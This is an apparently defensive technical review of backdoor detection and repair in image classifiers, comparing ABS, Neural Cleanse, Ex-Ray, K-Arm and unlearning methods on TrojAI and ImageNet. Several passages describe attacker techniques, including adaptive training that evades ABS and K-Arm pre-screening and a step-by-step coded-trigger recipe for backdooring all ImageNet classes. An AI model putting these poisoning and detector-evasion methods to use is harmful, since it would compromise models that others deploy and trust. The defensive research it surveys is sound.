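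For most combinations of network and trigger, the reconstructed triggers worked on 90 to 100% of test images. The lowest rate, 77%, was for a model that locates traffic signs in street scenes, but the rate for the benign version of that model was only 5%. The gap between backdoored and benign models was much narrower on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, where the best false trigger in a benign model worked on 80% of images and the rate for some backdoored models was 90%.

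The comparison with Neural Cleanse covered most of the same models. The table gives the range across network designs for CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB). It leaves out one traffic-sign model from the Neural Cleanse team.

| Dataset and trigger | ABS, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patches and perturbations | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
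| CIFAR-10, photo filters | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| GTSRB, patches and perturbations | 98–100% | 22–33% | 60–78% |
| GTSRB, photo filters | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

The columns measure slightly different things, so the table doesn't compare detection rates directly. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored models in which it flagged the target label, averaged over five runs, while the ABS figures are the average success rates of its reconstructed triggers. ABS still has a real advantage, because a threshold between its scores for benign and backdoored models would detect nearly all the backdoored ones.

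Neural Cleanse performs badly with only ten images, because a small pattern can then make the model give all ten a benign label by chance. Liu and colleagues tried to improve it by changing its settings. One change raised its detection of patches and perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network from 27% to 60%, but the share of benign models it correctly cleared fell from 100% to 72%.

Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image, which also put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers. Wang and colleagues had detected square triggers covering about a fifth of a traffic sign, so the limit evidently depends on the dataset and the model. With triggers of 4% or less, the two methods might have performed much more similarly.

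ABS works across trigger sizes only if the defender allows a large enough mask, although Liu and colleagues describe it as insensitive to trigger size. When the maximum mask size was at least the size of the planted trigger, the reconstructed triggers worked on 85 to 100% of images. With a maximum of 6% and a planted trigger of 14%, the rate fell to 33%. A cautious defender would therefore set a high maximum, but a larger mask also allows more false triggers.

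### Is one neuron enough?

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron can reveal the backdoor. The assumption was true of all the models in the main experiment, which had between two and eight compromised neurons on average, depending on the dataset and network. Any one of these neurons was enough to reconstruct a working trigger.

An attacker who knows about ABS could try to spread the backdoor across many neurons. Liu and colleagues tested three such attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which adds a penalty during the poisoned training:

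- The first penalises variation among the activations within a layer, so that no neuron stands out.
- The second penalises the average difference between activations on clean and triggered images.
- The third penalises the largest such difference.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the penalties until clean accuracy had fallen by about 3% or the penalised quantity was close to zero. The triggers still worked every time, and ABS still detected all of the models, but the defender had to try the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10. The attacks made compromised neurons harder to rank but did not remove them. The attacks targeted the neurons' activations, whereas ABS measures the effect of one neuron on a label's score. An attacker who penalised that effect directly might do better, and Liu and colleagues leave more sophisticated attacks to future work.

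The ABS paper also extends the method to several neurons by replacing A in the loss with the summed activations of all the compromised neurons found in a model. On 15 models, the resulting triggers looked no better than those from one neuron. This supports using one neuron for ordinary backdoors, but it doesn't test a backdoor that needs several neurons at once, because ABS had already found each of these neurons individually. To find such a backdoor, a defender would have to guess which neurons work together, and a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and many more groups of three.

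Later work found that ABS has a more basic problem. It can choose the wrong neurons even when a single compromised one exists. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with ABS, examined a backdoored model from the first round of the TrojAI competition. The compromised neuron ranked 134th in the stimulation test, but ABS tried only the top 10 and missed the backdoor.

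Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, criticise how ABS stimulates neurons. In an image network, a filter scans the whole picture and produces a grid of values called a feature map. They say the ABS code sets every value in a feature map to the same stimulation level. Real images may never produce such a strong signal, which could help explain the many false candidates. Their tool groups neurons with similar activations and stimulates one from each group. It generally found at least as many working triggers as ABS, though not for every trigger and network. It shortened the stimulation step, in one case from 301 to 120 seconds, but on some convolutional networks the grouping took longer than the whole ABS stimulation step.

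### Natural features that work as triggers

The 80% score in the benign CIFAR-10 models came from patterns that resembled antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some models had learned to rely on them so heavily that stamping antlers on other pictures changed the label to "deer". Liu and colleagues found that only 2 of 20 benign models scored 80% and that most scored below 65%.

Neural Cleanse has the same problem. Liu and colleagues ran it on a network backdoored to label any image with a yellow rectangle as "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, it found something close to the rectangle in about 60% of runs and what looked like a wing in the other 40%. A wing pattern is about as large as the patterns for benign labels, so the target label no longer stands out.

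Such a result is hard to interpret when the model's origin is unknown. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 models from a public collection, 15 that estimate a person's age group and 15 that classify gender. For one age model, they found a pattern that made it classify 88% of test faces as aged 25 to 32, while the next highest rate among the age models was 57%. They call the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but could not tell which because only its makers knew how they had trained it.

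*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports an even clearer natural trigger in a clean ImageNet model. A 25-by-25-pixel patch that seems to show a junco's eyes and beak made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The paper argues that such weaknesses are inevitable between similar classes and that a scanner should not report them as attacks. Training can also remove planted triggers more easily than natural ones. A natural trigger may reflect a real similarity between classes or a dataset bias that calls for better data.

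Ex-Ray, the method in that paper, checks whether a reconstructed trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes. For the birds, the defender would first find the smallest set of neurons for which copying their values from junco images into hummingbird images changes the network's output to "junco", and copying them the other way changes it to "hummingbird". The defender would then find the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural. The copying has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the label by suppressing hummingbird features as well as by adding junco features.

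On one group of TrojAI models, ABS alone detected 254 of 276 backdoored models but also flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 19 and the correct detections to 198, which raised overall accuracy from 71% to 88%. A defender who worries more about missed backdoors than false alarms might prefer ABS alone. Ex-Ray could also misclassify a planted trigger as natural if the trigger is made of the target class's own features.

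Shen and colleagues use a simpler test for triggers that work on one class only. If two classes are naturally similar, small patterns should turn each into the other. A planted trigger usually works in only one direction, and the reverse requires a much larger pattern. In rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, this test raised the average accuracy of their detector from 78% to 89%.

The final report of the TrojAI programme takes the danger of natural triggers more seriously. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones. One of their examples is a model that has learned to associate cows with grass.

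### ABS in the TrojAI competition

IARPA's TrojAI program gave these methods a harder and more independent test. In each round, teams received a large set of models, about half of them backdoored, and labels showing which ones. They submitted their detectors to a government server, which ran them on hidden models within a time limit.

The models in the early rounds classified synthetic traffic signs on street backgrounds. Round 2 used 22 network designs, with coloured polygons or Instagram filters as triggers. Some signs differed only in a small central symbol, so natural triggers were common, appearing in up to 40% of the clean training models. To make natural triggers rarer in round 3, the organisers used adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered images as it learns. In round 4, some triggers worked only at a particular position on the sign, and teams had only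 2 to 5 clean images per class instead of 10 to 20.

The table shows each detector's AUC on the hidden models. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, repeatedly redirects the search towards the most promising labels.

| Round | ABS alone, in Shen and colleagues | ABS alone, in *EX-RAY* | ABS with Ex-Ray | K-Arm |
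|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | not reported | not reported | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Although the two papers share most of their authors, they report widely different figures for ABS alone in rounds 2 and 3, probably because they used different versions or settings. In the notes to the published code, Liu explains that the competition version of ABS had improvements, including an extra term in the loss that raises the target label's score. This term makes ABS more like Neural Cleanse, since the search no longer relies on the neuron alone.

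ABS by itself fell well short of its 2019 results. Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 69% on the training models for the four rounds, excluding those with filter triggers. In the first round ABS reached 67%, slightly below the 72% of Neural Cleanse, which took too long to finish in the later rounds. Several conditions that had favoured ABS did not hold in the competition. Many triggers worked on one class only, so the backdoor no longer extended across the whole feature space, and some triggers were large. Trigger sizes in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and when the defender allowed masks of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

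Its successors did much better. The team at Purdue University, where ABS, Ex-Ray and K-Arm originated, achieved AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four rounds, according to the programme's final report. But results depended heavily on the implementation. In the fourth round, the three teams that used trigger inversion scored 0.90, 0.93 and 0.61. Reese and colleagues judged performance acceptable in more than half of the programme's rounds.

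They list some weaknesses that Neural Cleanse also has, such as trouble with large triggers and with several triggers for one target label. The Indiana University team showed that an attacker can exploit the search itself. Their method, GRASP, changes how quickly the model's output varies around triggered inputs, so that searches that follow gradients miss the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider methods that start from neurons more precise than searches on the input alone, but computationally demanding for models with many neurons.

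## Models with hundreds or thousands of labels

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label, so the scan takes longer when a model has more labels. Additional labels also create more chances for a false alarm in the outlier test and give an attacker more possible targets. A faster computer shortens the scan but doesn't prevent false alarms or attacks on many labels.

### The cost of a full scan

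Wang and colleagues scanned the YouTube Face model, which recognises 1,283 people, in 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 14.6 seconds per label. For more complex models, such as the Trojan Attack face models with 2,622 labels, they report scans of up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per label. Those models have twice as many layers and process much larger images, so each step of the search takes longer.

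The scan time per label can also rise with the number of labels. In the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues timed Neural Cleanse on networks of the same design and image size, with one clean image per label. A scan took 1,370 seconds with 10 labels and 50,400 seconds with 43, or 37 times as long for about four times as many labels. This is probably partly because each search had to find a pattern that works on 43 images instead of 10.

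These figures are for a trigger that works on images of every class. If it works on only one source class, a search over all the images can miss it, and the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels. The YouTube Face model has 1,283 × 1,282 pairs, or about 1.6 million. At 14.6 seconds each, they would take about 278 days, though a search that uses images of one class might run faster. Wang and colleagues tried the pairwise scan on a digit classifier, which has just 90 pairs, and found the backdoor. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could take log N times as much computation as an ordinary scan, instead of N times, where N is the number of labels, but they did not test it.

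### Stopping early

The approximate size of a pattern is clear after a few steps of a search, and most of the search goes into refining the pattern. Wang and colleagues therefore start a search for every label and stop once the 100 labels with the smallest masks stay roughly the same from one step to the next. They then finish the search for those 100 labels and for another 100 chosen at random, which they need to estimate how much mask sizes normally vary.

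On the YouTube Face model, the shortened scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The infected label was on the shortlist, and its anomaly index, which measures how unusually small its mask is, hardly changed. The shortened scan flagged only 9 clean labels, compared with 23 for the full scan, presumably because some of the 23 were not on the shortlist.

The target label can drop out of the shortlist in the same way, and the defender never returns to an excluded label. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI model with 14 labels in which the target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a shortlist of five excluded it. Across the training models from the first four TrojAI rounds, a defender using a shortlist classified only 58% correctly.

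### Sharing the effort among labels

K-Arm postpones that decision. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying new slot machines, whose payouts are unknown, and returning to good ones. In K-Arm, each candidate label is a machine, and a play is a short search that either finds a smaller working trigger or stops without one. To cover triggers that work on only one class, the defender adds a machine for each source–target pair. With N labels, that makes N + N(N − 1) = N² machines, or a million for ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

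After two bursts for every candidate, the defender repeatedly picks the one with the highest score:

(first size − current size) / time spent + β / current size

The first term is larger for masks that have shrunk quickly, and the second is larger for masks that are already small. (The paper prints the subtraction in the first term in reverse order, which would favor masks that grow.) Shen and colleagues set β to 100,000. Suppose that in ten seconds one label's mask shrinks from 6,000 to 5,000 and another's from 3,000 to 2,900. The first label scores 100 + 20 = 120 and the second about 10 + 34 = 44, so the defender continues with the first, even though its mask is larger and a shortlist would have dropped it. In about 30% of turns the defender ignores the scores and picks a candidate at random, so that a label with a bad start can recover.

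This helps because the target label often doesn't have the smallest mask early on. In a sample of 400 backdoored TrojAI models, it had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% after the first two bursts, but in around 90% by the end.

Running even two bursts on each of a million candidates takes too long, so Shen and colleagues add a pre-screening step. Poisoned training images still show their original objects, such as a cat labeled "airplane", so the model learns to give the target label a slightly higher score even on clean images. Pre-screening keeps a label only if it ranks in the top quarter of scores on at least 65% of the clean images. This step needs no search, and it reduced ImageNet's 1,000 labels to 20.

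The table shows Shen and colleagues' results on ImageNet models. Seven of the models had a trigger that works on every class, six had a trigger for a single source class, and seven were clean. The symmetric version of K-Arm also searches each pair of classes in the opposite direction, to rule out natural similarities between the two.

| Method | Trigger for all classes: accuracy | Time per model | Trigger for one class: accuracy | Time per model |
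|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71% | 61 hours | did not finish | over 11 days |
| Shortlist of 100 | 64% | 12 hours | 54% | 48 hours |
| ABS | 100% | 1.4 hours | 100% | 108 hours |
| K-Arm | 88% | 5 hours | 85% | 24 hours |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 100% | 4 minutes | 85% | 33 minutes |
| Symmetric K-Arm with pre-screening | not reported | not reported | 100% | about 1 hour |

Each accuracy figure is based on 13 or 14 models, so one mistake changes it by about 7 points. The time savings are large enough that this imprecision doesn't matter.

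Pre-screening is also the easiest part to attack. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty on the target label's score on clean images. A moderate penalty reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one reduced it to 40%. The penalties also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 80% to 71% and 66% respectively, which a user who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice.

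### Starting from neurons

ABS searches for suspicious neurons before it examines any particular label, so its running time depends mainly on the size of the network. It took 4,920 seconds (82 minutes) on an ImageNet network and 18,300 seconds (about five hours) on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network with 2,622 labels. Neural Cleanse had not finished on either after 96 hours. Nearly all of ABS's time on VGG-Face went into stimulating neurons. Reconstructing triggers took only 300 seconds because ABS does this for ten neurons, regardless of the number of labels. In the comparison between 10 and 43 labels, its total time rose only from 1,270 to 1,580 seconds.

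The advantage shrinks when the trigger works on only one class (108 hours in the table). ABS can also pick the wrong ten neurons, just as a shortlist of labels can omit the right one.

### Short lists in recent work

Researchers still avoid full scans of ImageNet. *CLIP-Inspector* searches class by class for a faint change to the whole image, using 32 steps per class. It scans 50 classes in under an hour, while Neural Cleanse takes six hours on the same hardware. At these rates, scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take *CLIP-Inspector* up to 20 hours and Neural Cleanse five days. But even for ImageNet, the experiments used 50 candidate classes, which always included the true target. A defender who picked 50 of the 1,000 classes at random would miss the target 95% of the time.

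*InverTune* (2025) removes backdoors from models like CLIP, which match images to any text and so have no fixed list of labels. The defender first identifies the likely target among ImageNet's 1,000 class names and only then reconstructs a trigger. *InverTune* argues that if the attacker's target isn't on the list, something close in meaning probably is. That is plausible for everyday objects but less so for a particular person or company logo.

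### Why more labels mean more false alarms

False alarms become more likely as the number of labels grows, however fast the scan is. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean labels would have suspiciously small masks by chance. If the sizes were also independent, a clean model with 10 labels would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. With 43 labels, the chance would be 63%, and with 1,000, a false alarm would be almost certain.

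The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of tests grows. With 1,283 labels, the threshold would have to be about 3.95 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The infected label in the YouTube Face model had an index of 3.91 in the full scan, slightly too low to be flagged at that threshold.

Real mask sizes don't follow this model closely, so the defender can't calculate the right threshold in advance and would have to measure it on clean models of the same kind. K-Arm has a similar requirement because it compares the smallest mask with a fixed limit, which Shen and colleagues set at 300 for TrojAI and 350 for ImageNet.

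Some false alarms come from a class's natural features, like the antlers that turned other pictures into deer, and a longer list of labels contains more such features. Shen and colleagues partly attribute the low accuracy of Neural Cleanse on ImageNet to them. A full scan searches every clean label at length, and the longer it searches, the more small natural patterns it finds. These patterns can also hide a real backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that when several clean classes have strong features of their own, their detection scores can be as high as the target's, so the target no longer stands out. The paper suppresses each class's natural features during the search. The score of a clean class should then fall sharply, while the target keeps the part of its score that comes from the trigger.

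False alarms depend on the dataset and the search method as well as the number of labels. In *CLIP-Inspector*'s tests, Neural Cleanse scanned 50 classes in each of five ImageNet models. It found one of the four targets and flagged 22 clean classes. With the same number of classes, it flagged 37 clean ones on a dataset of flowers and none on a dataset of everyday objects. *CLIP-Inspector*'s search found all four ImageNet targets without a false alarm, so a better search can avoid many of these errors, at least for 50 classes.

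### Backdoors for every label at once

The outlier test also fails when too many labels are infected. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) showed that an attacker can target all 1,000 ImageNet classes by poisoning about 0.16% of the training images. Earlier results had suggested that models with many labels might be hard to infect completely, because the triggers in the YouTube Face model became less reliable as Wang and colleagues added more of them.

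That is 2,000 images, or two per class, which is far too few to teach a network 1,000 unrelated triggers. Schneider and colleagues therefore made the triggers related:

1. The attacker runs 25 images of each class through a public image classifier and compresses its internal features to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes.
2. Each class gets a code of 30 bits. A bit is 1 if the class's average for that number is above the average for all classes, and 0 otherwise.
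3. The attacker draws the code as a grid of black and white squares, which covers 3.8% of the image, and stamps it on the poisoned images for that class.

Similar classes have similar codes, so an image poisoned for one class helps the network learn the triggers of others. Schneider and colleagues poisoned one image for each of 100 classes. As they added poisoned images for the other 900 classes, the attack's success rate on the first 100 rose from almost nothing to over 70%.

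With 2,000 poisoned images, the coded triggers succeeded 80.1% of the time, averaged over all target classes, while a separate random pattern for each class succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 5,000 images, the rates were 95.5% and 2.1%. With 8,000, the random patterns did about as well as the coded triggers. On larger label sets, with 12,000 poisoned images, the coded triggers succeeded 92% of the time for 4,000 classes and 47% for 6,000.

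Neural Cleanse did little against this attack. Schneider and colleagues gave it 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images, and allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most 2 points. Neural Cleanse reduced the attack's success rate from 80.1% to 70.1% in the model with 2,000 poisoned images, and by less than half a point in the models with 5,000 and 8,000. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images did about as well, so the reconstructed trigger added almost nothing. Removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning required about 40% of the clean training set, or half a million images.

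Reconstructing triggers may still work here despite this failure, because Neural Cleanse repaired the model only for the label that looked most suspicious, and every other label had a trigger too. When Wang and colleagues infected all 43 labels of a traffic-sign model and repaired it for every label, the attack's average success rate fell to 2.83%. Doing the same on ImageNet would be a fairer test. It would be slow but possible, requiring 1,000 searches, or about 61 hours at the speed that Shen and colleagues measured.

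A newer attack, *IU* (2026), targets many ImageNet classes with nearly invisible triggers. Three common repair methods, none of which reconstructs a trigger, reduced its success rate by less than 5 percentage points in most cases. The five detection methods tested in the paper also failed to detect the attack at a poisoning rate of 0.16%.

### Giving up the search for each label

Reese and colleagues cite the amount of computation required as one reason trigger inversion may be impractical at large scale. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this computation by not reconstructing triggers at all. They inspect only the network's last layer, which has a set of weights and a constant, called the bias, for each label. Poisoned training must give the target label the highest score whenever the trigger is present, which tends to distort that label's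 weights or bias. Their tool, DFBScanner, combines up to 62 measurements of these numbers and compares the result with the average for clean models.

On networks with 200 labels, the check took about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, while a full Neural Cleanse scan took more than 24 hours. The check detected 98% of 1,120 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7% of 84 clean ones. BARBIE, another detector that needs no clean images, took over five hours per model and wrongly flagged 68% of the clean models in a smaller test.

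DFBScanner identifies a likely target label but doesn't produce a trigger that the defender could use for repair. It also needs calibration. To choose its measurements and thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which a defender with one suspect model can rarely do. They tested it on models with at most 200 labels, so its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 labels is unknown.

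A defender who wants to repair the model can instead search for any input change that causes errors, whichever label results, as I-BAU does. One search then covers all the labels, so the computation no longer multiplies with their number. The search also doesn't rely on most labels being clean, so a backdoor can't evade it just by having 1,000 targets. However, the defender loses the comparison between labels, which was the main evidence that somebody had planted the pattern, and the repair may fix a natural weakness while leaving the backdoor in place. A model that writes free text has no list of labels to compare.

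## Fine-tuning the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger

Once the defender has a reconstructed trigger, they can undo the poisoning by training the model on stamped images with true labels instead of the false ones the attacker used. Wang and colleagues take a 10% sample of the clean training data, stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and train the model on the whole sample for one epoch. For the traffic signs, this means about 3,500 images, of which 700 carry the trigger. PubFig has only 5,850 training images, so they used all of them for that model.

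### What the training changes

A classifier calculates a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step raises the score of the label attached to the image in proportion to 1 minus that label's probability, and lowers every other label's score in proportion to that other label's probability.

Suppose a backdoored digit classifier is given an image of a 7 with the trigger on it and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to the target label 4, 0.06 to 1 and 0.04 to 7. Because the image is still labeled 7, the fine-tuning step raises the score for 7 by 0.96 units and lowers the scores for 4 and 1 by 0.90 and 0.06. These changes are large while the backdoor works and shrink as the model learns to answer 7.

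Some of the stamped images are fours, and they keep their label too. The trigger therefore appears with every label, so responding to it doesn't help the network predict the right one. If the defender left out the fours, the network could learn to rule out 4 whenever the trigger appears. The unstamped images help the network stay accurate on ordinary images.

Training changes a weight in proportion to the output of the neuron it comes from. Clean images barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so training on clean images alone does little to weaken the link between those neurons and the target label. Images stamped with the trigger activate those neurons strongly, so training on them with their correct labels can weaken the link. A reconstructed trigger can replace the planted one if it activates the same neurons.

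### Results and controls

Wang and colleagues repaired their six infected models in this way, then measured how often the planted trigger still worked. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning with the planted trigger instead of the reconstructed one, and again with clean images only.

| Model | Attack success before | After, reconstructed trigger | After, planted trigger | After, clean images only | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after, reconstructed trigger |
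|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

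Fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger removed the backdoor nearly as well as fine-tuning with the planted one. The largest gap was in the YouTube Face model, which still gave the target label to about one in fifteen images stamped with the trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted squares of randomly coloured pixels as triggers, fine-tuning also cut the attack's success rate to below 4.2%.

Clean accuracy fell most on the traffic signs, by 3.6 points. The trigger probably did not cause the drop, because training on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In the two Trojan Attack models, accuracy rose by more than 7 points. The attack had lowered it from 77.2%, and training on clean images alone restored it just as well.

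Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93% for all four BadNets backdoors, but nearly or completely removed the two Trojan Attack backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which a little ordinary training can reset, whereas BadNets training spreads the backdoor across all the layers.

Longer training on clean images alone can weaken a backdoor much more. Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, fine-tuned models for 20 epochs on 5% of the clean training data, with augmented (randomly altered) copies of the images. This cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 13.25% on traffic signs, and from 99.64% to 12.78% on CIFAR-10. Adding the reconstructed trigger cut the rates further, to 0.68% and 3.58%.

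### When an approximate trigger is enough

Wang and colleagues set all but the most important 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer to zero, and the backdoor attack still worked. The table shows how strongly each trigger activated that 1%, averaged over 1,000 images.

| Model | Clean images | With reconstructed trigger | With planted trigger | Reconstructed as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
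| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 89% |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 89% |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 86% |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 74% |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 47% |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 50% |

The match is close for BadNets but much weaker for the Trojan Attack, where the most important neurons for the two triggers also hardly overlapped.

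Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, which permanently sets chosen neurons' outputs to zero. They removed neurons in order of how much more strongly the reconstructed trigger activated them than clean images did. On traffic signs, removing 30% of the layer's neurons brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They had to remove far more than the top 1% because lower-ranked neurons could also activate the backdoor. In the Trojan Square model, removing 30% cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would have thought it had largely succeeded.

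Fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 3.70% in the same model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is the better repair. But fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.91%, so the reconstructed trigger accounts for only about 7 points of the improvement. The two models with poor reconstructions are also the two that could be repaired largely without a trigger, so these results don't show that a poor reconstruction can remove a backdoor that withstands clean fine-tuning.

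Yue and colleagues tested the effect of trigger quality more directly by changing only the trigger used in the repair. Their method, MCLDef, trains the network until its internal features for a stamped image resemble those for the same image without the stamp. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after repair was 2.22% with Neural Cleanse's reconstruction, 1.34% with a search given the trigger's size and location, and 0.66% with the planted trigger.

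The difference was larger, mostly in clean accuracy, for a trigger made of faint stripes across the whole image. Clean accuracy fell from about 85% to 82% after repair with the planted trigger, and to 74% after repair with the reconstruction. Both repairs nearly eliminated the attack, so a poor reconstruction can damage the model even when it removes the backdoor.

The planted trigger can also keep working after repair has disabled the reconstructed one. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of CLIP, an image-and-text model, to respond even more strongly to the trigger, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. After the reconstructed trigger had stopped working, subtracting more continued to weaken the planted one. They therefore continue for about ten more steps, unless clean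 accuracy falls below a set limit.

### Several triggers, many labels and little clean data

The traffic-sign model had nine white squares as triggers for one label, and each initially worked more than 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of searching and fine-tuning to bring every square's success rate below 5%. The same procedure brought the success rates of all triggers below 1% on digits, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig. However, Abad and colleagues still found working triggers after this kind of fine-tuning.

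If a defender repairs every label as a precaution, the unnecessary repairs seem to do little harm. When Wang and colleagues also repaired the labels wrongly flagged in the YouTube Face and Trojan Square models, accuracy fell by less than 1%. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), however, warns that cleaning extra classes may reduce accuracy. In its method, the defender repairs the candidate labels one at a time and keeps only the repair that stops the attack.

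Wang and colleagues found that neither the amount of training data nor the share of stamped images made much difference. They estimated that the repair takes one or two orders of magnitude less computation than training from scratch. But 10% of the YouTube Face model's training data is more than 37,000 photographs, and a defender may have far fewer. Yue and colleagues found that relabelled fine-tuning with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, still greatly weakened BadNets but reduced accuracy. They attribute the loss to the poor triggers that the search finds with so few images. Fine-tuning on the 500 clean images alone had almost no effect on the backdoor. The attack success rate after repair hardly changed between 5% and 10% of the training set.

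### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Another approach is to train the model away from the target label without giving it the correct one. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called BAERASER, which also reconstructs a distribution of triggers instead of a single one.

The search comes from *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019). That paper treats the effective triggers as an unknown distribution. The defender has no examples from it, but can test any candidate by measuring how often it works. For each label, BAERASER trains several small networks, called generators, to turn random noise into trigger patterns. Each generator minimises

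max(0, ε − p) − η·H

where p is the probability that the suspect model gives to the candidate label when the pattern is on an image, and H estimates how varied the patterns are. The first term is zero once p reaches the threshold ε, after which the generator improves only by producing more variety. Different generators have different thresholds. The defender discards patterns that don't work on enough images and keeps the rest for the repair.

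The repair then minimises

α·(clean loss − trigger loss) + β·Σ ωₖ·|θₖ − θ₀,ₖ|

The trigger loss measures how badly the model predicts the target label on stamped images. Because of the minus sign, training increases this loss, which is why the technique is called gradient ascent. The clean loss preserves the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. The last term penalises moving each weight θₖ from its starting value θ₀,ₖ, and ωₖ increases the penalty for weights that strongly affect the clean loss.

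Liu and colleagues compared BAERASER with fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers, using clean data equal to 5% of each dataset. The table gives averages over three attacks (BadNets, the Trojan Attack and IMC, which combines a backdoor with adversarial examples) and three trigger sizes.

| Dataset | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After BAERASER | Clean accuracy before | After fine-tuning | After BAERASER |
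|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.74% | 39.75% | 0.87% | 98.76% | 96.96% | 98.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.72% | 46.19% | 1.22% | 99.13% | 96.29% | 98.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.26% | 45.49% | 8.18% | 83.92% | 71.07% | 74.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.17% | 49.32% | 7.68% | 54.78% | 45.34% | 48.28% |

BAERASER did better on both measures, but the comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left success rates of 9 to 11%, not far above BAERASER's 5 to 8%. It did badly against the other two attacks, leaving the Trojan Attack's success rate at about 58%. Yue and colleagues' relabelled fine-tuning reduced that attack's success rate to 3.86% on the same dataset, also with 5% clean data. The networks and trigger positions differed, but a gap this large suggests that Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning was weak. BAERASER also lost 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, well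 above the "less than 5%" stated in the paper's introduction.

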